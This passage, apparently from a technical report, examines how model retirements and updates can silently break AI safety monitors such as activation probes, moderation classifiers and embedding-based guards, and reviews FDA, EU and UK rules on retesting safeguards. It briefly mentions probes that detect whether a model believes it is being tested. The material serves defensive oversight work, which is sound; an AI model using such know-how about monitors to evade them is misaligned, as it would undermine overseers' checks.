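These are minimum periods, and a model's planned life can be longer. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 as active, with retirement no earlier than 9 November 2027, a year after its release. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Constitutional Classifiers++ guarded in the published tests, retired on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its name.

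The notice periods also have exceptions, because OpenAI reserves the right to shorten them for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. It gave no reason in its list of shutdowns. A user of OpenAI's community forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown came "without required notice". A developer who needs four months to revalidate therefore can't rely on getting six months' notice.

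Using an undated name does not avoid retirement. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asks whether the alias gpt-5-mini will still work after its dated snapshot is shut down. OpenAI lists both for shutdown on the same day. Anthropic also retires the undated name for Claude Opus 4.5 together with the dated one.

Retirement dates can also differ between services that offer the same model. Anthropic says that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude have their own schedules. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer found a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for that model on Google's cloud service but none for the Gemini API. The release record should therefore name the service as well as the model.

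Pinning a model snapshot does not stop the provider from changing the rest of the service. From version 2026-10-21 of its API, Anthropic rejects requests that set the temperature, a number that controls how random a model's output is. A regression test that used a temperature of zero to make a text-only guard more repeatable would have to change. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so developers who kept regression tests there had to move them. Test prompts and results are safer on the developer's own systems.

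OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with its base model, and existing customers will be unable to start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. A company whose guard is a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January, eight days after it loses the ability to train a replacement this way.

A text-only guard can drift as well. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns a score for each category of harmful content. OpenAI has warned in its guide to the service that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies built on these scores may need recalibration over time. A company that blocks messages above a score of 0.8 may therefore have to choose a new threshold even though its own chatbot has not changed. Where the service offers a dated version of the moderation model, pinning that version postpones the problem until OpenAI retires it.

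### Retired embedding models

Embeddings are the only internal representation of a hosted model that customers commonly build classifiers on. When the host retires the embedding model, a classifier built on it can fail visibly at first and silently later.

The failure is visible when requests to the old model stop working. In *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, customers report errors from two retired embedding models, and a reply recommends gemini-embedding-001 as the replacement. AI Tools History Archive, which tracks retired AI products, gives 14 January 2026 as the shutdown date of text-embedding-004 on the Gemini API. Google listed 1 April 2027 as the same model's retirement date on its cloud service.

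The silent failure can follow when a developer gets rid of the error by typing in the name of the new model. According to Google's *Embeddings*, both gemini-embedding-001 and its successor, gemini-embedding-2, return 3,072 numbers by default. A classifier fitted to the first will therefore run on vectors from the second, although nothing about their equal length means that the 500th number carries the same information in both. Three other differences could affect the scores:

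- With the older model, the developer states the task (classification, for example) in a separate parameter. With the newer one, the instruction has to be part of the text.
- If the developer asks for shorter vectors, such as 768 numbers, the newer model scales them to length 1. With the older one, the developer has to do this.
- Given a list of texts, the older model returns one vector for each. The newer one combines them into a single vector unless the developer submits them in a different form.

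The last difference could be serious for a moderation system that sends ten messages at a time. The system would get one vector for all ten, and if only one message were harmful, the other nine could hide it.

A developer who learns that an embedding model will be retired should run the stored prompts through it while it still works and save the vectors. Without those vectors, realignment is impossible once the model is gone, although the developer can still refit the classifier on labelled texts.

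*Deprecation notice*, a post about OpenAI's 2026 shutdowns, includes a correction that text-embedding-3-small, an older embedding model, is not being deprecated.

### What pinning costs

Pinning keeps a component valid but forgoes improvements to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their newer models as safer and more capable. If a new release refuses attacks that the pinned model complies with, a developer who delays the release to keep a probe valid may make the system less safe. The right comparison is between the old model with its working probe and the new model with whatever safeguards are ready. If the release cannot be delayed, a text-only guard can be used until the probe is ready.

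Pinned software can also contain known security flaws. It makes sense to patch the software, keep the weights pinned, and then check that the stored prompts still get the same scores.

The second drawback is the deadline. A team with 60 days' notice should have its test set ready before the notice arrives, because labelling takes much longer than running the test. Google's cloud service blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it, so a team that waits until the last month may be unable to set up a comparison. OpenAI lets customers check shutdown dates automatically through its API, and some may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

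The third burden is the work of running several versions at once. Each probe needs its own weights, threshold and calibration scores for each version. With ten probes on each of three versions, a developer has 30 components to test and 30 thresholds to track. Large companies have far more versions. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 Claude models as active and two more as deprecated but still working. If each had its own set of probes, the company would have 18 sets to maintain.

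Storing old weights costs much less than serving them. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retires models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available, but the company has committed to preserving their weights. Anthropic, but not its customers, could therefore still run new test prompts through a retired Claude model to see how an old probe would have scored them.

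### Keeping the old model as the probe's reader

A developer who still has the old weights can use the new model to answer users and run the old model on the same text only to supply activations to the probe. Because the old model and the probe are unchanged, a given prompt gets the same probe score as before the update.

The drawback is an extra pass through the old model for each input, which for Llama-3.3-70B takes about 140 billion operations per token. The developer can stop the pass at the probe's layer, and for layer 31 of 80 this reduces the figure to

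140 billion × 31/80 ≈ 54 billion

operations per token. That is about 3.3 million times the cost of the probe alone. For a service with a million requests a day of 1,000 tokens each, it comes to 5.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 38 hours for this, so the developer would have to keep at least two GPUs running. The reader does not have to generate any text, and it can work at the same time as the new model, so it need not slow down the response much.

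If the probe needs that much computation, it loses its main advantage, because running Gemma-3-27B as a text-only monitor takes about the same amount. A developer who is willing to run a second model should therefore compare the old reader with an ordinary text-only monitor.

The reader can be much smaller than the model it protects. Sahoo and colleagues fitted toxicity classifiers on embeddings from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, which takes about 1.2 billion operations per token. A developer could keep such a reader pinned however often the main model is updated. It is in effect a text-only guard that the developer can train with a few thousand labelled examples.

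An old reader cannot replace every probe. It has only the old model's abilities, so it may miss a harmful request in a code or language that only the new model understands. It may also be unable to process the whole prompt. For example, the configuration of Llama-3-8B allows 8,192 positions, while Shire and Kim list 131,072 for Llama-3.1-8B. If a probe is meant to detect something about the model itself, such as whether it believes it is being tested, running it on the old reader would describe the old model, not the one answering the user.

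These limits matter less during a changeover. The developer can keep the old reader running for a few weeks while testing a refitted probe on the new model, and compare their decisions on live traffic. If a random 5% of conversations is enough for the comparison, the extra computation falls to a twentieth.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Some official documents call for developers to retest a component after an update. The most detailed procedure is the one for medical devices. US law allows a manufacturer to get permission for changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

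A plan has three parts. The right-hand column applies each one to an imaginary medical chatbot with a probe that detects signs of an emergency.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | Possible entry for the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Fine-tune the model on new clinical text every quarter, then refit the probe and set a new threshold |
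| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, evaluate performance and release the update | Test on 6,400 ordinary conversations and 330 emergencies of each type; release only if the false-positive rate is between 0.75% and 1.25% and detection has not fallen by ten points for any type |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how it will control the risks | A missed emergency could delay care, so the old version stays in service until the new one passes |

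The plan is valuable because the manufacturer commits to the tests and pass marks before seeing any results. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer does not release it. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

The guidance covers both the model and the safety component if both are part of the device. The FDA expects the impact assessment to consider how a change affects the device's other functions, so a manufacturer that changes only the model still has to consider the probe. But the changes have to be specific enough to test, which would make it hard to include a switch to another company's future model. The guidance makes recommendations and does not apply to general chatbots that are not medical devices.

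### The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fits a large AI developer's situation more closely. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose models could pose "systemic risks", such as helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

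A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, its risks and the measures against them, and justifies the company's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. Examples are a serious incident and further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities. If the company causes the change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment and update the report before making the changed model available. It must also generally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

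The duty applies to the model, but it also covers safety components indirectly, because the Code's mitigations include filters that monitor a model's inputs and outputs. If a company's argument for releasing a model depends on a probe that catches requests about weapons, an update that breaks the probe undermines the argument.

The weakness is that the company needs grounds to believe this has happened. A company that checks only AUROC may have no such grounds, even if the probe now misses half of what it used to detect. Under the Code, the company decides how to measure a particular classifier, so its own procedures have to require retesting the probe's false-positive and detection rates.

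### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act itself has a stricter rule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in machinery. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

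A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. A provider can therefore reduce later work by describing expected changes in advance, as with the FDA's plans. For a system that continues to learn after release, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined beforehand and included in the technical documentation.

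The rule applies to the whole system, including any probe that is part of it. Suppose a recruitment tool uses a probe to detect when the model is relying on an applicant's ethnicity. An unplanned model update that makes the probe unreliable could affect the tool's compliance even if the model's recommendations stay as accurate. The same update might not matter legally if the probe played no part in meeting the requirements. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

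These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The delay does not affect the separate duties for general-purpose models. The rule on substantial modification does not apply to a chatbot with no high-risk use.

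### UK guidance on evaluating safeguards

The UK's AISI deals with safeguards most directly. In February 2025 it published principles for evaluating the safeguards that developers use to prevent misuse of advanced AI systems. They are voluntary. They set out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, including which misuse they should prevent and by whom.
2. Describe the safeguards and how they work together.
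3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient, for example by having experts attack them.
4. Plan how to keep assessing them after deployment.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan together are enough.

AISI's approach assesses safeguards rather than the model's capabilities, so it clearly covers a probe that blocks harmful requests. The fourth step, which matters most for updates, is for developers to decide in advance how they will reassess their safeguards and what they will do if the results are no longer good enough. A developer could use the fields of the release record as a list of triggers, so that any change to the weights, precision or chat template requires reassessment. Software could then detect the change by comparing hashes, without anyone first having to suspect that the probe had failed.
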